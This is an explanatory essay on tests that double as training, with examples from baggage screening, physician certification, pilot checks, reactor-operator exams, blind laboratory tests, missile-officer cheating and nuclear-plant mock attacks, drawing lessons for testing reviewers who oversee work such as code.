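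Researchers already use PERFORMS sets to evaluate AI readers, as in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. An AI reviewer that judges each case separately with a fixed threshold would keep the same hit rate however rare faults were. But as faults become rarer, a smaller share of its flags would be right, as in the table, and the people who check those flags may start to ignore them.

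Making faults as rare on the test as they are at work would remove this difference, but it requires a very large test. If 1% of cases are faulty, a test with 50 faults needs 5,000 cases. A more practical compromise is to use fewer faults and not tell overseers how many there are, as Miglioretti and colleagues did, and to measure the false alarm rate on real work, where sound cases are plentiful. An organisation can also hide test cases in normal work. Adding 50 faulty test cases to 5,000 real cases that already contain 50 faults raises the share of faulty cases from 1% to about 2%, which is much closer to the real job than a test where half the items are faulty.

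## Airport baggage screening, where the test is also the training

For more than twenty years, airports have hidden test cases in the normal work of baggage screeners. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether the threat was a projection, and the airport records the result as a measure of performance. Each projection is both practice and a test, so airport records can be used to see what happens to scores when the same images are used for both.

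### How threat image projection works

The machine typically projects threats into 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was a projection, a message confirms the hit, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. If there was no projection, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to a projected threat in time gets a message about the miss.

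Projections give screeners more threats to find, which matters because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. They also provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks. But this feedback can mislead screeners who encounter only projected threats, because they may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection.

The score is normally the hit rate. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses projections both to monitor its screeners and to maintain their skills, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

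### Four years of projections at one airport

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners at an international airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. The machines projected threats into the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags. The average screener saw 345 projections every half-year, and so inspected nearly 12,000 bags. The airport had two types of machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 threat images, and replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

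The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the scores became less reliable. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each screener's results into two comparable halves, correlated the two hit rates across screeners, and averaged the correlation over 10,000 random splits. The table shows how many projections each screener had to see for the scores to reach a given reliability.

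| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining. In the first half-year, about 75% of screeners saw enough projections to reach 0.8. In the eighth half-year, only 18% did, partly because more screeners were spending time on other work or on machines outside the study.

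The rows of the table follow from the usual rule for how reliability grows with test length, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. To raise reliability from ρ₁ to ρ₂, a test needs k times as many comparable items, where

k = ρ₂(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρ₂)).

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9 times as many projections. Multiplying 93 by the unrounded factor gives 359, which differs from the reported 357 because of rounding.

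The formula's predictions closely matched the reliability the researchers measured for smaller numbers of projections, even though the formula assumes comparable items and each projection appears at a random position in a different bag. A company that seeds faults at random in its reviewers' work could use the same formula to estimate from a pilot how many faults it needs.

### The ceiling effect

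The scores became less reliable even though they contained less random error, because the differences between screeners had shrunk even faster than the error. This was probably due to a ceiling effect, in which most people score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good screeners from very good ones.

Suppose screeners' long-run hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 100 projections per screener, each measured rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the reliability is 0.70. Now suppose every screener learns to miss half as many threats, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The average rises to 90% and the standard deviation falls to 3 points, but the standard error falls only to about 3 points. The reliability drops to 0.50, and each screener would need about 230 projections to bring it back to 0.70.

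Screeners' scores can approach the maximum because they have improved at screening or because they remember the test images. In both cases the test becomes worse at ranking them, so a fall in reliability is not evidence of score inflation.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found a similar problem in cabin baggage screening. The 333 screeners had worked with the image library for several weeks before measurement began, and most seem to have reached the ceiling by then. Even with seven months of data, the correlation between hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33.

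The researchers also studied 74 screeners of hold baggage, who had practised on images that weren't in the test. Here the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Keeping the practice images separate may have helped, but the hold-baggage library was also harder, and it showed each bomb in fixed, complete images of bags, which removed the variation from random placement.

Over 16 months, the odd-even correlation for hold baggage reached 0.94, but the correlation between the first eight months and the last eight was only 0.75. Both comparisons divide the same period in half, so the lower figure suggests that the screeners' ranking changed over time, perhaps because some learned faster than others.

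Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The TSA also replaces images that nearly everyone catches, and checks whether those that many screeners miss are unrealistically difficult. Replacing easy images restores some of the differences between screeners' scores but makes scores harder to compare over time. If the library gets harder every year, screeners may be improving even while their hit rate stays at 85%. Old images could be used to put scores from different years on the same scale, but they are also the ones screeners know best.

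### Better skill or familiar images

The hit rate at the airport could have risen because of experience, training or better selection of staff, or because screeners saw the same threat images repeatedly. Buser and colleagues could not separate these causes with their data. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), contains an earlier draft of the article that called familiarity with the images "perhaps more likely" than better detection. The published version leaves the question open.

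At the average rate, a screener who worked at the airport for all four years would have seen about 2,760 projections, or roughly 1,380 from each library. That is only about one per image, but each library showed every threat object from four angles, so the screener would have seen each object four or five times, in addition to any projections before July 2015. Familiarity with the objects is therefore a more likely explanation than memory of particular images. This familiarity is also part of what the airport wants, since knowing how a bomb looks from several angles helps screeners recognize real bombs that resemble those in the library.

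An airport could investigate this by comparing screeners' hit rates on images they are seeing for the first time and images they have seen before. At least 100 images in each library were new every year, and each was effectively a sealed item until it first appeared. The new images might be harder or easier than the old ones, but the airport could check this by comparing hit rates on both sets among newly hired screeners, who have seen neither.

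This comparison would show whether screeners had become familiar with particular images, but not whether they had learned quirks of the projection software that also appear in new images. To find out whether the skill carries over, the airport needs to test screeners with threats that the software didn't generate.

### Covert tests with physical objects

The airport regularly sent people through security with prohibited objects, and rotated the people so that screeners wouldn't recognise them. Buser and colleagues used 1,184 of these covert tests, all with objects hidden in cabin baggage. The screeners found 79% of the objects, a lower hit rate than on projected images.

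Screeners who did better on projections also did better on the covert tests. A screener whose projection hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of finding the object, with a 95% range of roughly 1.25 to 1.72. (The article's text gives 1.48, but its results table gives 1.46.) The average detection rate was 79%, so a screener with a projection hit rate one standard deviation above the mean would find about 85% of the objects, and a screener one standard deviation below it would find about 72%. The analysis accounted for the type of object, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

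The projection scores therefore kept some validity for ranking screeners, but overstated how many threats the screeners would find. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projections shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. The size of the overstatement depends on how well real attackers hide things. The 79% partly reflects the airport's choice of tests, since the odds of success at the hardest of three difficulty levels were about an eighth of those at the easiest.

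Earlier evidence was mixed. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) compared projection scores with covert tests. According to Buser and colleagues, the paper found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, and concluded that the validity of projection scores was still unclear. The newer study makes it more likely that the scores have some validity, but it covers only one airport.

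The covert tests also served as training, because the airport discussed each result with the screeners involved. This probably had little effect on the scores, since the screeners in this analysis averaged 2.5 covert tests and more than 1,000 projections. But the projection score for each covert test covered the six months before and after it, so it included some results from after the discussion. The study therefore shows that the two measures are related, but not that an earlier projection score predicts a later covert result.

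The same covert tests could help explain the rising hit rate. If screeners had become better at finding threats in general, they should have found more of the physical objects too. The researchers' model had no term for time, so it doesn't show whether they did. With about 590 tests in each half of the four years, the estimated change in the covert hit rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That could reveal a large improvement but not a small one, and only if the airport kept the tests equally difficult. The tests also have to stay secret, which has been a problem in government tests at US checkpoints.

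### Unrealistic images and easy bags

Projected threats sometimes look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from a European airport. They considered 34% of the images unrealistic, after adjustment for the deliberately large share of missed threats in the sample.

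Some images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or one lying at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Others showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag, suitcase or backpack.

This doesn't mean that screeners found a third of the threats by spotting flaws. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the 600 images, mixed with threat-free images. Threats shown at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not, possibly because people have to recognise the threat before they notice the overlap. The researchers estimated that without the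 odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Leaving out simple bags made a much larger difference, lowering the hit rate by about 10 points. An attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener's results on a tray with a phone and a belt are a poor guide to how well that screener would do against an attacker. The equivalent in code review is a seeded fault in a ten-line script. Nothing about the fault gives it away, but it is far easier to find than the same fault in a large program.

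The estimates come from a statistical model of existing images, not from an experiment that added or removed flaws, and they may not apply to newer machines that show bags in three dimensions. The researchers suggest projecting fewer threats into simple bags, without stopping altogether. Checking finished images before use would also remove the flaws, but this works only where screeners can't see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match the image.

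### The missing false alarm rate

The hit rate can also rise because screeners flag more bags. Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm rate to test this. Their system recorded only how many bags screeners rejected when there was no projection, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as by containing too much liquid. In Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier study of cabin screening, the share of bags that screeners flagged when there was no projection ranged from 0% to 19%.

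Differences this large could also affect the comparison with covert tests. A screener who sends more bags to be searched will catch more projected threats and more physical objects, even if they are no better at reading X-ray images. The airport still benefits from the extra catches, but it has to search more bags and its queues get longer.

Even with a false alarm rate, d′ would not fully separate skill from willingness to flag. It assumes that the evidence for a threat varies equally among harmless and dangerous bags. In Buser's thesis, a laboratory experiment supported a different measure for X-ray screening,

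dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)),

where s is the standard deviation of the evidence in harmless bags divided by that in dangerous ones. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For X-ray images, s is about 0.6, perhaps because some threats are much easier to recognise than others.

Suppose a screener has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, then starts flagging more freely, and the rates rise to 89% and 15%. With s at 0.6, dₐ is 2.2 both times, so the screener's ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones hasn't changed. But d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.3, which looks like a loss of skill, while the hit rate alone looks like an improvement. Tests of code reviewers may have the same problem, since some faults are far easier to find than others.

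Hold-baggage systems can measure false alarms properly. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the screeners worked away from the passengers, so the system could show them complete stored images, half of which contained no bomb. At a normal checkpoint, the screener can see the real bag and would notice the substitution.

### Gaps in the American records

Large-scale testing can still fail to produce useful national figures. TSA policy required every airport to report its projection results each month, but GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported none in fiscal year 2013. Some had new X-ray machines with incompatible software, so the TSA had switched projection off for an extended period, and screeners on those machines lost a source of practice as well as a test. Some older machines couldn't send results automatically, and staff hadn't uploaded them by hand.

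The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe how screeners were doing nationally. The TSA used the results it had to decide which images to replace, but did not analyse them for national trends. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said their local security directors used the scores to decide who needed training. The TSA agreed to collect the missing results and to study which kinds of threat screeners found hardest and which retraining raised their scores. But a rise in projection scores after retraining could again come from familiarity with the images, so the TSA would also need results from threats outside the library.

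## Evidence from professional certification

The airport could not tell how much of the rise in its screeners' scores came from greater skill, partly because it had no comparison group that practised less. The American Board of Family Medicine (ABFM), which certifies family physicians in the United States, has run an experiment with such a group. Several professional bodies, including the ABFM, use tests both to teach people and to judge them, and their rules for keeping the two uses apart vary widely.

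### The family physicians' trial

The ABFM offers a practice assessment with 25 multiple-choice questions each quarter. Physicians rate their confidence in each answer, then immediately see whether it was right, with an explanation and references. They can look things up, and there is no time limit or pass mark.

*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports a trial in which the board repeated some of its questions. The participants were 26,258 physicians and residents (doctors training in the specialty) who had completed the assessment in a baseline period. The researchers chose six questions for each person to repeat, starting with those the person had answered wrongly but confidently. Over the next five quarters, people in five randomly assigned groups saw their six questions again once or twice, and a control group did not.

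In the sixth quarter, the five groups got 58.0% of these questions right and the control group 43.2%, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. In the tenth quarter, everyone answered rewritten versions of their six questions. The five groups got 58.3% right and the control group 52.4%, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

| Repetitions | Original questions, quarter 6 | Rewritten questions, quarter 10 |
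|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| One | 51.8% | 55.7% |
| Two | 62.2% | 60.1% |

Two repetitions helped more than twice as much as one. In both cases, the gain on the rewritten questions was about 40% of the gain on the original ones.

The rewritten questions came a year after the original ones, so the smaller effect mixes forgetting with limited transfer, and we can't conclude that 60% of the learning failed to transfer. The researchers could have separated the two by giving half of each group the original questions and the other half the rewritten ones in both quarters.

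The control group's results complicate the comparison further. Its score was 9 points higher on the rewritten questions, which may have been easier. But if these physicians got the usual explanations in the sixth quarter, that test was a repetition for them too and would have helped them catch up. Forgetting and catching up both make transfer look smaller than it was. However, each rewritten question corresponded to one the physician had already seen, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to questions on other topics, let alone to patients.

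The control group also shows that retesting people on their own mistakes can be misleading. The researchers picked questions that physicians had answered wrongly, so scores started at or near zero. The control group reached 43% without repetition, through the first explanation, ordinary learning or lucky guesses. Without that group, the whole rise to 58% would have looked like the effect of repetition. A company that retests its reviewers only on the faults they missed will see an improvement even if its training is useless.

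Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) summarises an analysis of 16,751 physicians who used the same practice assessment. On questions they first got wrong and later got right, their confidence rose more when they saw exactly the same question again than when they saw a "clone" question about the same concept. Some of the extra confidence may therefore have come from recognising the question.

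### Practice assessments and board examinations

*Knowledge Self-Assessment Engagement and Family Medicine Board Examination Outcomes* (Wingrove, Bazemore and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether physicians who use the practice assessment do better on the assessments that decide whether they stay certified. The researchers analysed the results of 24,926 physicians from 2018 to 2023, of whom 90.3% passed. Physicians who had completed all four quarters of the practice assessment in the year before scored higher than those who had completed none, even after the researchers adjusted for previous examination results, age and several other factors.

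Physicians chose whether to practise, however, and only about a quarter of them completed two or more quarters. Adjusting for an earlier score doesn't remove differences in motivation. Motivation seems to have mattered, because physicians who answered their practice questions in the first month of the quarter did better on the later examination. Answering early probably didn't improve their scores by itself. More likely, these physicians also prepared in other ways, and the researchers suggest that answering early may be a sign of enthusiasm.

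Comparing the trial's random groups would avoid this problem, but six repeated questions are too few to have much effect on a whole examination score. A better experiment would encourage a randomly chosen group of physicians to complete all four quarters, then compare the whole group's examination results with those of the other physicians.

Scores on a practice assessment can also be too low. Wingrove and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians did better on high-stakes examinations than on the practice assessment, even though they felt less confident. People may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. If a company compares its reviewers' practice scores with their scores on a test that counts, it could mistake extra effort for learning.

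Since 2019, the ABFM has also offered a quarterly assessment that counts towards certification, as an alternative to its one-day examination. Other American medical boards use similar continuing assessments, but Price, Wang and colleagues noted in *Spaced Repetition in a Cohort of Practicing Physicians* (2022) that most had not systematically built in repeated questions.

A continuing assessment can teach physicians and still count toward certification if the board scores only their first answer to each question and gives the explanation afterwards. If the board repeats missed questions, it should not score the repeats, because physicians may simply recognise them.

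### First-look manoeuvres at airlines

Airlines also test pilots' rarely used skills before training, to see how well pilots have kept them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes a voluntary scheme that lets airlines design their own training. The scheme includes "first-look" manoeuvres, those that pilots are likely to get worse at without practice.

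Instructors must not brief the crew on a first-look manoeuvre. They grade the crew's first attempt in the simulator on the same scale they use for later checks. The manoeuvre can open the session, follow a warm-up on other tasks, or come up during a simulated flight. There is no penalty for doing badly, but the crew must then practise until proficient before the main evaluation.

Suppose crews fly a manoeuvre correctly 70% of the time on the first attempt and 95% of the time after an hour's practice. The rise to 95% shows that the practice worked, but only the first-attempt rate shows how well the crews would have coped if they had needed the manoeuvre the day before.

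The FAA stresses that first-look results are mainly a measure of how well an airline's crews retain their skills as a group. The same design would suit a company that trains its reviewers every quarter. If 40 reviewers each judge five unseen items before the teaching starts, and 75% of the judgments are right, the average has a standard error of about 3 points. For a single reviewer, the standard error is 19 points. (Both figures ignore differences in difficulty between the items.)

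First-look results can still have consequences. An airline may ask the FAA to count some of them towards a later check, but a qualified evaluator must then grade them. Airlines can also apply to lengthen their training cycle from 24 months to as many as 36 if they can show that skills last. Both arrangements give people a reason to want good results, though the FAA does its own evaluation before confirming a longer cycle.

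The list of manoeuvres is another weak point, because pilots who know what is on it can prepare even if nobody tells them which one is coming. A manoeuvre that always begins the same way may also be easy to recognise. The Boeing 747 pilots found their drills easy to recognise but struggled when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

Evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in 2013, also puts measurement first. Each recurrent training module starts with an evaluation phase, and instructors use what they see there to decide what the crew needs to practise.

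Simulator results can't show how crews behave on ordinary flights, so evaluators also observe captains at work. With the FAA's approval, an airline can do these checks at random and without notice. It must check each captain at least once every 24 months, and each year it must do at least half as many checks as it has captains. The crew will presumably behave well once an evaluator is on board, but they will have had no chance to prepare.

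### Reuse limits for nuclear reactor operators

First-look grading works because nobody has practised the manoeuvre recently. A licensing examination comes straight after months of training, so the people who write it have to control what applicants practise on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets power plants write the licensing examinations for their own applicants, subject to its approval, so the same organisation may teach the applicants and write their test. The 2021 edition of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* limits both the reuse of test material and the contact between people who know the examination and applicants who will take it.

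The written examination for reactor operators has 75 questions. At most 56 can come directly from the question bank, which holds questions from earlier examinations and training tests, including licensing questions from other plants. At least eight must be new. The rest must be bank questions changed enough that applicants won't recognise them. For example, the writer can change the conditions so that a previously wrong answer becomes the right one, and an applicant who has memorised the old answer will get the question wrong. Changing only the unit number doesn't qualify.

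An oversight test could use the same method. If "less than or equal to" was a bug in an earlier version of the room-booking code, a new version could describe a building where classes need a gap between them, which makes the same operator correct. A reviewer who flagged it from memory would raise the false alarm rate.

Even with the 75% limit, an applicant who had memorised the entire bank would probably pass. The pass mark is 80%, or 60 of the 75 questions. The applicant would get 56 right from memory and need only 4 of the other 19. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be enough about 74% of the time. Memorising the whole bank may be harder than learning the subject, but then the protection comes from the size of the bank, not the limit on reuse. A company with 200 items in its practice pool couldn't safely take three quarters of a test from it.

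Operators also have to pass a practical test, which has tighter rules. Every simulator scenario must be new or significantly modified. A modified scenario needs at least two events that weren't in the plant's previous two licensing examinations, and applicants must not be able to recognise it from its starting conditions or the order of events. Several crews can take the same scenario on the same day if the plant keeps them apart until all have finished, but examiners can't use it again on later days.

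Applicants also perform individual tasks, such as operating a particular system. Applicants for reactor operator perform 11, and at least two must be new or modified. At most three can come from the last two examinations, and the examination's author must pick those at random.

Anyone who knows the examination in detail has to sign a security agreement. Until the examination is over, that person can't plan or give lessons for the applicants, coach them on the job or grade their quizzes. Staff can't tell applicants how many tasks come straight from the bank. Future applicants can't watch the practical test, because the NRC doesn't want it to serve as their training. A small company may find it hard to spare a good instructor for months, but it could divide its staff between writing the test and teaching.

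If a plant's bank is open to trainees, new questions and scenarios can go into it only after the last examination that uses them. They then become practice material, as in the rotating pool described earlier.

The simulator itself can reveal what is on the test. It may store a scenario's starting conditions, a list of planned malfunctions or a recording of a trial run, and engineers may be able to see these on screens in other rooms. The NRC expects plants to secure or erase this information. The equivalent in a code-review test would be a version history that shows which line the test builder changed.

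### Open and blind tests of laboratories

Even if the test material stays secret, people usually know when they are taking a test. Research on medical laboratories shows how much that can matter. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends laboratories samples with known contents and checks the results they report. Under US federal regulations (*42 C.F.R. Subpart I*), these samples must resemble patients' specimens where possible. But most tests are open, meaning the staff know which samples are tests.

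Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent up to 42 certified laboratories blood samples openly as part of a test, along with samples from the same batches disguised as blood from ordinary patients. A result was unacceptable if it was off by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. If the true level was 10, for example, anything from 6 to 14 was acceptable.

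The laboratories got unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. The blood was the same, so harder samples can't explain the difference. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories made a special effort on samples they knew were tests. Some of the extra errors may also have come from routine handling of patients' samples, which is part of the real job.

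In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on the two kinds of sample. Seven met the 80% standard on the open test but would have failed it on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter clinically, though two of the seven laboratories had discrepancies large enough to need further investigation. An open test can therefore identify a laboratory that can't measure lead at all, but it is a poor guide to how often a competent laboratory makes mistakes in routine work.

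*Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) found a similar gap in fungus identification. It compared open tests of 188 laboratories in New York State with the routine work of 88 of them. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but higher in routine work for several other fungi. This gap probably reflects the tests' low fidelity as well as extra effort, because the open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions. The open tests were reliable enough to predict error rates on other open tests accurately, but they were not fully valid because they understated the errors in routine work.

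Laboratories also get better at proficiency tests as they gain experience with them. Westgard, a website on laboratory quality control, points out that they may only be learning how to pass. Disguised samples can help show whether their routine work has improved too, as covert tests can for airport screeners.

Forensic laboratories have similar problems. Analysts are supposed to treat open tests like ordinary casework, but *Blind testing in firearms* notes that the tests have different packaging and paperwork from real cases, and that other researchers have found the tests too easy. In 2009, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a forensic centre in Houston introduced them for drugs, firearms, fingerprints and other evidence. Staff first had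 to study how each section received its cases, so that the fake ones would look real. The centre still runs the open tests that its accreditation requires.

A few blind cases can be enough to change how people behave. Parsons and colleagues suggest that using them occasionally might discourage laboratories from giving test samples special treatment. Overseers who know that any case could be a test have a reason to treat every case with the same care. But a few blind cases can't measure anyone's error rate precisely.

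### Cheating among US missile officers

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*). The tests covered emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. According to the Flathead Beacon, they were part of a training and evaluation system meant to keep every launch officer fully proficient.

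Investigators discovered the cheating when they found test material on officers' phones during a drug investigation, according to Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*. The test results had not revealed it. Air Force Global Strike Command said at first that one officer had sent answers to 16 others and that 17 more had admitted at least knowing about it. The number of officers implicated soon rose to 92, almost half of the base's launch officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reports that about 40 of them were suspected of cheating and that the rest had probably known and kept quiet.

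The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to get promoted. Many hoped to become instructors, which took "absolute perfection" on the tests, according to WRVO (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force scandal* reports that Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, head of Global Strike Command, called the emphasis on perfection the root of the problem.

Even a skilled officer can't keep getting perfect scores for long. Suppose an officer has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and takes a 30-question test every month. The officer has a 99% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark on a given test, but only a 40% chance of a perfect score. The chance of 12 perfect scores in a row is about 1 in 58,000. If nearly everyone has a perfect record, the scores probably reflect help on the test more than knowledge of the material.

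The Air Force's investigation found that commanders pressured young officers to score highly while tacitly condoning ways of helping crew members who might fall short. In the report's words, quoted by the Observer-Reporter, this "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating". If a test is only practice, a trainer would want colleagues to go over the answers together.

Wilson also blamed four officers, according to ExchangeMonitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*. He said they were central to the cheating, which may have begun in November 2011, and that it would probably never have happened without three of them. Both explanations can be true, because a handful of people supplied the answers and the demand for perfect scores gave dozens of others a reason to accept them or stay silent.

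Average scores would have been a poor way to detect cheating. KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating* reports that the Associated Press obtained records showing that scores in the summer of 2013, when dozens of officers allegedly cheated, were among the lowest of that year. The Air Force pointed out that the tests differed from month to month. If 40 of about 200 officers each gained 3 points by cheating, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, and a slightly harder test would hide that increase.

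The base's missile commander resigned, and nine other officers lost their leadership positions. According to PBS, they included the two leaders of the group that oversaw the unit running the monthly tests. Global Strike Command also set up teams to collect solutions from front-line staff (Garamone, *Air Force addresses aspects of cheating scandal*).

The Air Force's main change to the tests was to record only whether an officer passed. The officer in the example above would no longer gain by turning a 97% into a 100%. Officers close to the pass mark could still gain from cheating, and a pass no longer shows whether an officer has slipped from 99% to 91%. An instructor needs the score to decide what the officer should practise, but a promotion board does not need to see it.

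## Evidence from red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, one team plays the adversary and another defends, often on the real site or system. The organisation uses the result to grade the defence and to teach the defenders. The missile officers' tests had fixed questions, but here the attackers choose where to strike, so the grade also depends on their skill and on what the rules let them do.

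A grade can rise even if the everyday defence has not improved. Defenders who know the date can bring in extra staff or their best people. Safety rules agreed by both sides may exclude the attacks that would be hardest to stop. A scenario is easier the second time, and a debrief that explains it well enough to teach from also makes it unusable as a later test.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

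The NRC began running mock attacks on American nuclear power plants in 1991. Plants must be able to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers' numbers, training, weapons and tactics. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) examined the reports on 80 evaluations up to September 2001. Each evaluation could include several attacks.

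The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the site during the exercise. Many plants also used the time to train their guards, add barriers or increase the number of defenders, and these plants did much better.

| Defence, according to the reports | Evaluations | Lost at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the exercise | 45 | 10 (22%) |
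| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The gap is 32 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 12 to 53. Plants chose whether to prepare, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of the effect of preparation. The reports were also incomplete. They recorded extra guards in only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 had used more guards than the security plan provided for, with an average increase of 80%. So at least 7 of the 35 plants in the second row must have had extra guards, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

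The guards may have learned something from the preparation, but plants could return to their old defences afterwards. In November 2000 the NRC stopped letting plants add guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise. The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs mock attacks at its own nuclear sites, instead let sites strengthen their defences beforehand but required them to make the improvements permanent, and sent inspectors back to check. The exercise therefore tested the defences the site would have afterwards.

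The attackers were often weak. Plants supplied off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers, none of whom had training in terrorist tactics. Some of them had an interest in seeing the defenders win. Most carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the judges couldn't tell when anyone had fired or been hit. The exercises were also easier because the NRC never tested several parts of the design basis threat. The official in charge said that testing them would have produced too many defeats and might have ended the programme.

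Plant staff also learned less from the exercises than they could have. The NRC held a closing meeting at the plant, but its written reports took an average of 98 days, and plants then had an average of 51 more days to fix problems permanently. The NRC objected that GAO's findings were mostly historical and did not account for its improvements since 2001.

### Dropping the grade

The NRC relaunched the programme in 2004, and a 2005 law requires mock attacks at least every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the exercises the agency ran in 2025. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command helped design attacks on each site's possible weak points, and electronic equipment simulated the weapons. The NRC rated the defence effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. No year since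 2018 has had more than two ineffective ratings.

This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the 1990s, when 29 of the 80 evaluations included a defeat. The attackers, the rules and the design basis threat have all changed, and the older figure counts evaluations with at least one defeat rather than single exercises. Because defeats are now so rare, the ratings also have the same ceiling problem as the baggage screeners' scores.

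In February 2026, NRC staff proposed to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues that the ratings had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios, and that simulations and time-outs could distort the outcome. A defeat would no longer count as a violation in itself, though plants would still have to correct the weaknesses it revealed. Plants could also write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, using targets and attack routes the NRC chose.

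The commissioners agreed to both changes in April. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will go further after the current three-year cycle, when each plant will run a single exercise itself and the NRC will only observe. Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), called this "a stage-managed event" and warned of conflicts of interest. The NRC's staff had acknowledged that plants might write scenarios of uneven quality and that the public might see the oversight as less independent.

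Dropping the grade could make the exercises better training because managers, with less at stake, would have less reason to argue for easy scenarios and may be more willing to try ones their guards can't yet handle. But the NRC will no longer report formal outcomes to Congress, and a plant that writes its own scenarios and runs its own exercise can hardly provide an independent measurement. The change would be easier to defend if the NRC kept a smaller set of graded exercises that it designed and ran itself.

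### Guards who saw the scenarios

Live exercises are expensive, so DOE sites use computers to simulate attacks and test only some of them with real guards. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000. Before a test in June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. The guards won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

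The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before the test. The order of the attacks was still secret, but certain events in each simulation revealed which scenario had begun. Both guards denied that seeing the simulations had influenced them. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

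A surprising win doesn't prove a leak, because the computer model might have underestimated the guards. The site used that model to plan its defences and held live tests partly to check it, so the leak spoiled the measurement of both the guards and the model.

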